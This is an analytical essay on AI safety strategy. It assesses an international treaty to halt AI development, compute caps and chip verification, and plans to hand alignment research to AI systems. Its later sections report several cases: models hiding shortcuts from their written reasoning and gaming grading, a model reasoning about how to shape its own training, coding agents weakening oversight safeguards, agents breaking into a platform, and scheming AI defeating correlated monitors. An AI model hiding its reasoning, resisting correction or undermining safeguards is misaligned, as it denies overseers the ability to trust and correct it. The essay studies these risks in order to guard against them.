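One objection to passing national laws first is that a partial halt favours less careful developers, who can catch up while careful countries stop. Scher and colleagues largely agree. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They argue that the halt has to cover everyone, starting with the United States and China.

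ControlAI answers that there will never be a treaty unless somebody goes first. A legislature could combine the two answers by passing a law that takes effect only when rival countries accept the same limits. This would remove most of the risk of going first. But the law would restrict nobody until the rivals agreed, and Phase 0 of *A Narrow Path* relies on early national action to prevent superintelligence for 20 years.

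An agreement also has to arrive in time. After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on November 21, 2026, to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. According to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026), experts have two more years to write the text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. Russia has resisted binding rules, and the United States proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. The US proposal is indirect but discouraging evidence of how the Trump administration would respond to a binding limit on AI.

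The comparison is somewhat unfair to the halt plan, because MIRI's draft needs only two governments to begin. The START nuclear weapons treaty, also an agreement between two rivals with inspections, is a closer match, and it took nine years of intermittent negotiation. Governments can move faster after a scare, and Scher and colleagues wrote the draft partly to have a text ready if that happened.

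A fast agreement would probably be narrow, though. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect. An equivalent AI treaty would cover the largest data centres and training runs, which are easy to find, but not research on algorithms. That omission would be serious because a cap on computing power weakens as algorithms improve.

### Counting the chips

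Scher and colleagues expect smaller chip sites to be harder to find. They think inspectors can easily find a site with 100,000 H100s and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Their threshold for declaring a cluster is 16 H100s. Officials in a cooperative country can find small clusters through sales records, compulsory reporting and interviews with technicians, but finding them is hard when the government itself is hiding them.

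*AI 2040: Plan A*, a more recent plan published in July 2026 by a team that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a verified deal between the United States and China that could tolerate a small share of hidden chips. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the United States can be confident under the deal that at least 98.5% of China's chips are at sites it can audit.

Scher and colleagues point out that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. Suppose a country has the equivalent of a million H100s and hides 1.5% of them, or 15,000. Under the assumptions about chip speed in MIRI's draft, those chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 11 weeks, and they would pass the draft's 10²⁴ cap within a day. The country could spread them over 15 sites of 1,000 chips each, and Scher and colleagues can't say whether inspectors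 would find sites of that size. Training across separate sites is harder, but better methods could make it easier, which is why the draft bans research on distributed training.

The draft allows challenge inspections of suspicious sites with 24 hours' notice. But the Executive Council must approve each one by consensus, and its first two members are the United States and China, so either country can block an inspection on its own soil. A veto would look bad, and the other country would still have its own satellites, spies and informants, but it might be left with a strong suspicion and no proof.

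Once inspectors have found the chips, they must be able to tell whether the owners are training models or only running existing ones (inference), which the draft allows. The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* reports that nobody had built a demonstration good enough to make the post's author confident of substantially slowing training. It was still unclear whether governments could deploy such a method quickly. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that secure controls inside the chips would take another two to five years to develop.

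The fallback in these plans is to switch off any chips that inspectors can't verify. This is technically sound but politically difficult, because businesses and the public would lose AI services they already use. A government willing to sign the agreement might not be willing to shut them off.

### Real governments and idealised ones

Another common objection is that these plans assume governments will behave much better than they do. *A Narrow Path* calls for national AI regulators to be independent of political decision-making. Chinese regulators often lack that independence, and local officials have protected favoured industries. Early in a campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors, until Beijing sent its own inspectors. Officials in a city with a prized AI company might be just as protective.

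MIRI's draft also raises a legal difficulty in the United States because it would stop researchers from publishing some of their work. The closest American precedent is a rule that treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, including a private citizen, produces it. Scher and colleagues note that the courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional.

The proposed answer to the general objection is to depend less on any one government's honesty. Data centres would have inspectors from both countries, high-risk organisations would have auditors from both, and whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad. Independent regulators are not essential, since China already accepts international inspections of civil nuclear sites even though its nuclear regulators answer to the Communist Party. These measures seem adequate for catching companies and local officials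 who cheat against their government's wishes, but they are much weaker when the national leadership wants to cheat, because it can veto a challenge inspection.

Some readers worry that a government could use the tracking of chips and researchers to control its own citizens. Scher and colleagues accept that risk but argue that the current course is worse, because it may leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence.

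### Computing power and capability

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit computing power instead. This limit becomes less effective over time because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations.

Their draft assumes that the operations needed for a given capability fall threefold each year. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used the same rate to project about a 27-fold improvement by the end of 2026. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on a single scale and estimated a higher rate, around sixfold a year.

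In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, so a cap of 10²⁶ would not have stopped them. Kaplan added that public estimates of the computing power used to train these models had typically been too high. A government that based its cap on such estimates would set it too high.

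If efficiency improves *r*-fold a year, a capability that needs *C* operations today will need *C*/*r*ᵗ after *t* years. The table applies this formula to a frontier-sized training run and to the largest cluster that owners may keep undeclared under MIRI's draft.

| Years from now | FLOP to match a 10²⁶ run of today, at threefold | Same, at sixfold | Days for 16 H100s to match a 10²⁴ run of today, at threefold | Same, at sixfold |
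|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 730 | 730 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 243 | 122 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 81 | 20 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 27 | 3 |

If the compute needed to train a given model falls sixfold a year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years. That is slightly less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. The compute needed would fall below MIRI's cap after about 2.6 years, or 4.2 years if it fell threefold a year. ControlAI's policy brief for the United States proposed requiring developers to have a licence above 10²⁵ operations. The model would fall below that threshold in 1.3 years at the sixfold rate and 2.1 years at the threefold rate.

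The columns for 16 H100s are more worrying for MIRI's draft. Scher and colleagues chose that size partly because such a cluster would need two years to reach the 10²⁴ cap. After two years of sixfold annual progress, it could produce a model as capable as today's 10²⁴ models in under three weeks. Even without progress, there is a smaller gap. The draft caps further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP, but 16 H100s can do that much in 73 days, although the largest models would not fit comfortably on so few chips.

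The draft's main limit is already out of date. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ because they expected models of that size to be safe with the algorithms of mid-2025. After one year of algorithmic progress, a government would have to lower the limit to between about 1.7 and 3.3 × 10²³ to hold capability to the same level.

The draft provides for lowering the cap. Its technical body tests newly trained models and can propose changes, and its director can lower the cap immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. Scher and colleagues value the consensus rule because it protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them, but it also lets either the United States or China block tighter limits. At sixfold progress, the two would have to agree on a new cap roughly every year.

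The most important repair is the restriction on research. The draft bans work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and it allows developers to use only approved techniques in any run above 10²² FLOP. Suppose that a dangerous model needs 10²⁶ FLOP with today's algorithms, so that a cap of 10²⁴ leaves a hundredfold margin. For that margin to last the 20 years that ControlAI wants, efficiency could improve by at most 26% a year (1.26²⁰ ≈ 100). The current rate is 200% to 500% a year. The plan therefore depends on the research ban, and a ban that only halved the current rate would let the margin run out within a few years.

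Scher and colleagues think the ban is enforceable because so few people do this work. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But they acknowledge that a handful of researchers with ordinary hardware could pursue a different approach to AI, and that intelligence agencies might miss them. As of August 2025, Scher and colleagues doubted that running existing models could do much to advance superintelligence, and they warned that controls on inference would have to be more invasive if that changed. By late 2026, AI agents were writing most of the leading developers' code and doing a growing share of their research. This makes the ban harder to enforce, because inspectors who track people can't see work that a few people hand to many agents.

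*A Narrow Path* instead restricts research by banning AIs that improve other AIs. When critics called this too costly, its authors replied that the ban covers only systems found through mathematical optimisation, not code written by humans. One critic pointed out that this still includes ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system. Another objected that monitoring large data centres would not stop algorithms from improving. People could presumably still improve algorithms without AI under the ban, but they would lose the AI tools that now do much of the work. The ban would therefore slow progress more today than in 2024, and developers would resist it more strongly.

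The draft also keeps chips scarce by tracking new ones from the factory onward, banning the design of more efficient ones, and letting the Executive Council limit annual production. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar grows only about 1.3-fold a year, so better chips are a smaller problem than better algorithms. Scarcity could still help indirectly. Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test ideas. But the draft does not require approval for runs below 10²² FLOP, and one undeclared cluster of 16 H100s can finish about 50 runs just under that limit each year.

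Waiting weakens this link whatever happens in politics. A frightening accident could strengthen several other links by making governments more willing to sign, admit inspectors and punish cheats, but it would not reverse the efficiency gains made before it. If the accident came three years from now, the cap would have to be 27 to 216 times lower than a cap set today to have the same effect.

### Holdouts and defectors

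The draft's threats look credible against most countries. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them, so a country outside the agreement would find it hard to buy chips or the equipment to make them. Members, meanwhile, could go on using AI under supervision. If a holdout tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, then sabotage its data centres, and finally bomb them. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's nuclear programme and the air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as precedents.

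The nuclear record is less encouraging by the standard of Scher and colleagues, who believe that the world would not survive a single failure with superintelligence. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but the world has had to survive several failures. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without signing the treaty, and North Korea withdrew from it and then tested one.

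Deterrence is weakest between the United States and China. Under the draft, governments should not treat a measured strike on their data centres as a provocation, but no government could rely on that restraint when the target has nuclear weapons. The Executive Council reviews strikes afterwards, but a country that launched one could veto a finding against itself.

The withdrawal rules have a similar problem. A country that leaves must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. North Korea's case suggests that a determined government will accept heavy penalties, and a government that planned to race would have little reason to give a year's warning. Because the draft lets chips keep running, a defector could move quickly. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and factories, which would force a defector to spend a decade or more rebuilding. They decided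 that the benefits of existing AI, and a milder treaty's better political prospects, were worth the added risk. They also mentioned devices that would let each side shut down the other's chips, but left them out of the draft.

The two leading countries will keep the agreement only as long as both prefer it. China may want to leave once it learns to make its own advanced chips, because it would then lose less by leaving. The United States may change its mind after any election.

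### Ending the halt

MIRI's *Summary* of its research agenda describes a short pause that would let governments prepare a long moratorium. During the moratorium, scientists would learn enough about AI systems to solve the safety problems with confidence, society would adapt, and people could keep using narrow AI in fields such as medicine. The central safety problem is alignment, or making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend.

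The exit conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest include:

- a strong field of alignment research that has been solving problems successfully for years;
- an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence;
- firm controls on misuse and proliferation;
- a cautious, internationally monitored project to develop AI.

The agreement's fifteen articles include none of these. The agreement has unlimited duration and forbids superintelligence outright, so ending the halt properly would require an amendment that both the United States and China accept. Either country could block that amendment after the conditions were met, or leave the agreement before then.

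The second condition doesn't specify whose consensus counts. A statement that tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025 has the same gap. It calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and strong public support. Both consensus conditions also depend on evidence that a halt makes hard to collect. Scher and colleagues argue that the toughest alignment problems will probably appear only in very capable systems, and their draft agreement bans training such systems. A long record of success on weaker models might therefore be poor evidence about superintelligence. The monitored project could gather better evidence by training slightly stronger models under close supervision, and the draft allows exceptions to the cap for safety evaluations. But that would mean starting to loosen the halt before its exit conditions were met.

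Alignment research may also fail to mature. Scher and colleagues want the halt to be long enough to allow for this, and they think five years might not be enough. But a longer halt is more likely to collapse. If the risk of collapse were 5% each year, a halt would have only a 36% chance of lasting the 20 years proposed in *A Narrow Path*. For a 90% chance, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.5%. The risk is also likely to rise as algorithms leak past the cap and governments grow impatient. Scher and colleagues say leaders may eventually have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. If leaders abandoned the agreement, the plan would end in the race it was meant to prevent, though with whatever safety knowledge researchers had gained by then.

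That knowledge could still be very valuable. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that delaying superintelligence gives society "more time to solve the various problems that it represents". Plan A accordingly sets a date for superintelligence, whereas MIRI's draft sets conditions. Rodriguez and Cox describe a cautious decade of work on alignment, after which superintelligence arrives in 2040. A date is easier to agree on and harder to dispute, and a halt of fixed length has less time to break down than an open-ended one. But if alignment takes 25 years, a fixed date could allow superintelligence too early. A permanent ban, as in the Sanders bill, avoids that error, but only while it remains in force.

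A treaty could combine a condition with a date. It would specify which body judges whether the condition has been met, what evidence that body must see, and what happens if the condition is still unmet after, say, ten years. The parties might then have to choose between renewing the halt with a lower cap and letting the monitored project train somewhat larger models. Both choices carry risks, but governments could prepare for them over a decade. Under the present draft, they may not have to decide until one government is already threatening to leave.

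## Testing plans that end in a safe handoff to AI systems

A halt buys time for alignment research, but somebody still has to do the research. Plans in the second family give most of that work to AI. People build an AI system that can do safety research, establish that they can trust it, let it help make the next system safe, and hand over once its judgement is better than theirs. Read backward, the chain looks like this:

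1. In the end state, trustworthy AI systems with better judgement than ours keep still more capable systems safe, and people no longer check each result.
2. Just before that, each generation of AI must have helped to make the next at least as trustworthy as itself.
3. Before that, people must have good evidence that they can trust the first AI researcher.
4. Before that, the AI researcher must be about as good at alignment research as the best people.
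5. So a researcher can start today on ways to supervise and test AI systems.

The plan fails if the tests of trustworthiness give the wrong answer, if developers have no time to run them, or if AI becomes dangerous well before it becomes good at safety research.

### Four versions of the plan

The best-known version is OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the new team, wanted to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then run it with vast computing power to align superintelligence. Other AIs would help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. The team would search the resulting model for bad behaviour and signs of trouble in its inner workings. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models and confirm that its methods caught the worst cases. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing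 power the company had secured so far.

The main argument for handing off to AI systems comes from Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* Anyone who could align a superintelligence without AI help could also build a trustworthy AI researcher at the level of top human experts, since that is no harder. People might also be able to build the AI researcher but need its help to align a superintelligence. The route through an AI researcher is open whenever the humans-only route is, and perhaps at other times too. This argument is convincing about difficulty, but it leaves out speed. An AI that can do alignment research at that level can probably also do the research that makes AI more capable, and developers might then reach superintelligence sooner. Carlsmith sees this danger and wants developers to slow down as well, but he doubts that the world will manage a long pause.

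Joshua Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) sets out a plan for an imaginary responsible developer called Magma. Magma first advances its AI as fast as it can and spends most of its safety budget preparing for later dangers. Once AI makes software research about three times as fast, Magma begins to steer toward one of three outcomes. It can join a long coordinated pause, which Clymer prefers whenever it is plausible, hand AI development over to AI, or drop out of the race and spend its remaining resources on safety.

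In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) describes a different plan for each level of political will. In Plan A, strong international cooperation provides about ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading AI company has only its lead of two to nine months, and it hands over to AI systems quickly and perhaps shoddily. In Plan D, a small team does what it can with limited computing power inside a company that mostly doesn't share its concern. These plans are close to the set of conditionals that Katzke and Bullock wanted from a robust theory of victory, although they vary with political will rather than with how hard alignment turns out to be.

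The other three plans make different assumptions about trust, time and the order in which abilities arrive:

| Plan | Before people rely on the AI | Time | Order of abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Evidence convinces the machine learning and safety community | Four years, ending in July 2027 | An AI alignment researcher comes before superintelligence |
| Clymer | The AI is at least as trustworthy and capable as human developers, including in wisdom | AI can automate AI research by about the start of 2028 | Extreme risks stay low until AI makes software research about three times as fast |
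| Carlsmith | People can evaluate the research, and either the AI isn't scheming or they can get good work from it anyway | No fixed period, but developers must make time | An AI able to escape human control can also do top-level alignment research |

Scheming here means that an AI covertly pursues a hidden objective.

### The end of Superalignment

Superalignment had resource problems before anyone could test its technical assumptions. According to Fortune (2024), half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said that OpenAI never gave it the promised computing power. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team ten months into its planned four years.

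The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, the promised amount would be only about 1.25% of the total by the deadline. By Greenblatt's classification, Superalignment began with a commitment from a willing company and ended in something like Plan D.

OpenAI still intends to automate research. In September 2026, the company reported in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher up to a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In the 2023 plan, an automated researcher was only the first milestone, and the team was supposed to have used it to solve the whole problem by July 2027, eight months before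 OpenAI's current target date for building one.

The new researcher would work on deep learning in general as well as on alignment, so OpenAI will again have to decide how much of a scarce resource goes to safety. Carlsmith lists too little computing power, money and staff among the ways his plan could fail, and says he has no clever response. A handoff plan should therefore include a step that the 2023 announcement took for granted: the developer keeps funding safety research when its other teams want the same chips.

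### Time to check each system

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress using time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In January, METR (2026) noted that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, and the best public models had reached a horizon of 27 hours.

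If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) during a check that takes *t* months. The two shorter periods below are the ends of the range in Greenblatt's Plan C, and three years is the upper end of the range in his Plan B.

| Length of the check | Growth at a 7-month doubling | Growth at a 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 months | 2.4 times | 5.7 times |
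| 18 months | 5.9 times | 32 times |
| 3 years | 35 times | 1,024 times |

Suppose a developer spends 18 months checking a model with a 27-hour horizon. By the end, the newest models could do about four weeks of full-time work at the old rate, or about five months at the new one. The developer would have good evidence about a model that few people still wanted to use, but much weaker evidence about its replacements.

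These multiples are rough. Time horizons measure performance mostly on software tasks with checkable answers, and a 32-fold longer horizon doesn't make a model 32 times as dangerous or as hard to check. METR also acknowledged in January that its estimates for the newest models were very uncertain and that it had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks. But the problem doesn't depend on the exact rate. If time horizons doubled every five months, they would still grow twelvefold during an 18-month check.

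AI can also shorten the check. If AI assistance cut the check from 18 months to nine, the horizon would grow 5.7-fold in those nine months, about as much as during an 18-month check at the old rate. So developers could keep up if AI sped up checking as much as it sped up everything else.

Clymer relies on a similar effect. He expects most safety progress to come late, when researchers have AI help, and calculates that eight months of research at ten times the normal speed would equal about six years of normal research. But part of that work is people deciding whether to believe a result. If that part makes up a fifth of the work and doesn't get faster, while the rest goes ten times as fast, research overall speeds up only about 3.6-fold, and eight months equal about two years and five months. Letting AI judge the results would recover the lost time, but only if people already had grounds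 to trust its judgement.

AI research is also getting faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an investigation that METR carried out inside Anthropic. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

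Clymer thought that making software research three times as fast would make overall progress about 1.5 times as fast. If AI accounts for at least half of the rise that METR found, then Anthropic has roughly reached the point where Magma should stop advancing as fast as it can and choose an outcome. The low end of METR's range makes this uncertain. Still, a developer following Clymer's plan should have finished much of its preparation by now, including work on security and on getting reliable safety research out of AI.

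Clymer's timing looks good so far. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Faster progress hurts the plans for a short lead most. A lead of two doublings of the time horizon lasted 14 months at the old rate, which is in the range of Plan B. At the new rate it lasts about seven months, which falls under Plan C.

Progress could still slow down before AI takes over AI research completely. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects full automation considerably sooner, but he has become only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating. A shortage of computing power for experiments hasn't prevented the pace of progress at Anthropic from doubling, but it could still slow progress later. If it does, developers will have more time for checks at the stage when they need it most, but a plan shouldn't count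 on that.

### Which abilities arrive first

Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. In some work, success means raising a number, such as a score for how well a model predicts text. In work that resembles ordinary science, researchers run experiments and can usually settle disagreements about the results with data. In conceptual work, such as philosophy or predicting how a superintelligence would behave, people rely almost entirely on thinking hard, and experts often continue to disagree. Alignment research includes all three kinds. Carlsmith expects AI to become reliable at the experimental part first. Large numbers of AI systems working as researchers could then improve the methods for testing AI, until people can trust it with the conceptual part too.

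OpenAI's figures give the experimental part some support. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which the company published in November 2026, estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these rates:

| Type of task | Earlier in 2026 | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person two to four hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
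| Tasks that would take a person four to eight hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code for running and serving models | – | 25% (August to October) |

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so better agents may not account for all of the rise. Monitoring training runs is useful for safety, and 79% is encouraging, but an unsupervised monitor that fails one time in five needs a backup. On two- to four-hour tasks, more than half of the attempts fail or need help, so people must still check which results to use. None of these rates measures how well an agent judges whether another AI is safe.

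METR's November tests came closer to that. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is a large part of what an automated alignment researcher would have to do, and weighing arguments is most of conceptual research. These are only two tasks, and the METR staff judged usefulness by their own standards. Models could also improve quickly, as they have at coding, but for now they are weakest in the part of alignment research that people find hardest to check.

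AI's ability to cause trouble is further along. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in suggests that AI systems will be able to do serious damage for some time before people can use them to determine whether a new system is safe. It doesn't refute Carlsmith's assumption about the order of abilities, which concerns AI that could escape human control for good. He expects such an AI to be good at alignment research, partly because it would need to align its own successors.

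An honest AI that does alignment research could also mislead people. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that automated research could produce a compelling but catastrophically wrong safety assessment even if no AI was scheming, because alignment research includes many vague tasks that people cannot supervise well. For example, an AI might learn from human feedback which arguments convince reviewers, then write a safety case with a serious gap that neither it nor the reviewers notice.

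Carlsmith is somewhat optimistic, because companies want AI to do vague work in many fields, such as product design and medical research, and so have a strong commercial incentive to learn how to evaluate it. But he gives two reasons this may not be enough. First, companies may automate AI research first and learn to judge vaguer work only later, with much more powerful systems. Second, a mistake in a safety case might leave no second chance, whereas a developer who makes a mistake in ordinary research usually loses a training run and can try again.

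### Evidence that an AI is trustworthy

People can judge research by examining the result or by considering who produced it and how. Carlsmith's example is a detective who believes a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent. The inference works only if the suspect couldn't have invented such a story. Likewise, a reviewer can catch a colleague's honest mistakes more easily than errors hidden on purpose. When people can't fully check an AI's results, they have to rely more on evidence about the AI itself.

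The reasoning a model writes before it answers is one source of that evidence. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement.

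Google could detect the problem because it had another way of spotting shortcuts. This is encouraging for tasks where cheating leaves evidence, and it strongly supports Google's rule against penalising what models write in their reasoning. It helps less with conceptual research, where there may be no other measure to compare with the written reasoning. Google also reported that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

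In a footnote to its 2023 Superalignment announcement, OpenAI anticipated a more serious problem. It said that some of its assumptions might break down in future, including the assumption that models could not detect and undermine supervision during training. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026), by the safety lab Apollo Research, reports related behavior. GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions in training would affect future models, seemingly to protect goals that it believed its developers wanted.

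This isn't evidence that GLM-5.3 undermined its training, and its apparent motive was benign. But Apollo warns that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to preserve them. Moving safely from one generation to the next depends on training being able to correct whatever the previous generation got wrong, and such a model could prevent that correction. If a model behaves well in training to avoid correction, its good behaviour is also weaker evidence that it deserves trust.

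Automated researchers may also weaken oversight for more ordinary reasons. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. An automated alignment researcher would work on such safeguards every day, so its developer would have to prevent it from weakening the safeguards it was assigned to improve.

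Under Clymer's test, Magma may leave AI development to AI agents if they are at least as trustworthy as human developers and the institutions that hold those developers accountable, and at least as capable in every way that matters for safety. This standard is sensible because human developers aren't perfectly trustworthy either, but it is harder to meet than it looks. A company with a thousand human researchers can expect some of them to object to a bad decision, whereas a thousand copies of one model may all make the same mistake, even if each copy is as trustworthy as the average person. The test should therefore compare whole organisations, including how likely each is to notice and correct its own errors.

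Outsiders may also find it hard to check the result. OpenAI's 2023 definition of success required evidence that would convince the wider machine learning and safety community. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how difficult that could be. Anthropic gave METR deep access but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The assessment covered the pace of research, not whether Anthropic's models are trustworthy, but evidence about an AI researcher would probably contain commercial secrets too. If so, the community would have to trust a small group of evaluators.

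### When safeguards fail together

Developers answer many of these worries by using several safeguards at once. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes one such plan. At several points during training, researchers audit the model using many methods in parallel. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, go back to an earlier point in training, and try again until they have a model that seems well aligned. If they keep failing in consistent ways, they change plans and try to explain why.

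Such a plan needs safeguards that fail for different reasons. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques with seven failure modes, or conditions in which a technique has a real chance of failing, to see how much the techniques' failure modes overlap. They point out that if all the techniques had the same failure modes, using several would give no more protection than using one. Their comparison is conceptual and doesn't give failure rates, but simple arithmetic shows how much the overlap can matter.

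Suppose a developer has three safeguards, each of which misses 10% of dangerous models. If the misses are independent, all three miss only one dangerous model in 1,000. Now suppose that 5% of dangerous models are good at hiding, and that each safeguard misses 90% of these. Each safeguard still misses 10% overall if it misses about 6% of the other dangerous models. But all three now miss 3.7% of dangerous models, 37 times as many as before.

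A fourth safeguard with the same weakness lowers that figure only to about 3.3%, whereas one that misses 10% of models whether or not they are good at hiding lowers it to 0.37%. The developer therefore gains much more from adding a safeguard with a different weakness, even though both have the same miss rate on their own.

Scheming could easily be such a shared cause. Carlsmith notes that a scheming AI could distort behavioural tests and perhaps, if it could manipulate its own internal states, the tools people use to look inside it. Limits on what an AI can access fail for partly different reasons, since they can stop an AI that has passed every test of its character. Clymer therefore wants Magma to work on these limits as well as on alignment. But if the developer uses the same AI to monitor the limits, scheming could make them fail too.

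Retrying after a failed audit creates another problem, because each retry gives a misaligned model another chance to pass. Suppose that audits miss 10% of misaligned models and pass every aligned one. If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, about 9% of the models that pass are misaligned. If only one attempt in ten does, the figure is 47%. The audits are equally accurate in both cases, but in the second the developer typically needs more attempts to get a pass. A developer that passed on its tenth attempt should therefore trust the result much less than one that passed on its first. This makes Anthropic's rule about changing plans after repeated failures an important safeguard, and it would be stronger if it specified how many failures trigger the change.

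### Handing over research and handing over decisions

Carlsmith uses "hand-off" more narrowly than some other planners, to mean the point at which people no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring that alignment research is safe and good. He uses Leike's term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) for an AI that safely does alignment research at the level of top experts. People may still supervise such an AI, so using one is not necessarily a hand-off. He leaves open how much of a role people should keep, since slower human checks might add safety but make a developer less competitive.

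The difference became a public dispute in November 2026. In *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke in favour of keeping people in charge, without naming Anthropic.

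Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. As Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026), he said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Anthropic said it trains its models not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

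Amodei's distinction is reasonable, and most people who ride in a self-driving car don't think they have given up self-government. But alignment research falls between his two examples. A person can assign it as a task with a goal and a deadline, but its results also help determine which goals the next system has and whether people think it is safe to deploy. An AI that did all of this research would greatly influence those decisions without formally making any of them.

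OpenAI drew a similar line in September, when it said that its staff still choose what to research and which findings to follow up, and decide whether to train larger systems, stop work or release a model. That is a meaningful check as long as those people can disagree with the AI for good reasons. Suppose an AI system doing research recommends training a larger model and supplies a 2,000-page safety case, and a manager approves it because the AI's last 50 recommendations turned out well. In practice, the AI has made the decision. Clymer marks this as a separate milestone, the point at which Magma "de facto defers" to AI about whether to continue building more capable systems.

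A plan should therefore treat research and decisions as separate links, each with its own tests. If an AI makes a mistake in an experiment, somebody can often repeat it. A decision to deploy a much more capable system may be impossible to reverse, so a good record in research is not enough to justify leaving that decision to AI. The people involved also need the time and knowledge to refuse. Wang and Altman would presumably agree that humans should keep control, but a company also needs a way to keep it once its AI does more research than anyone can read.

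### Trust in stages, and the way out of a halt

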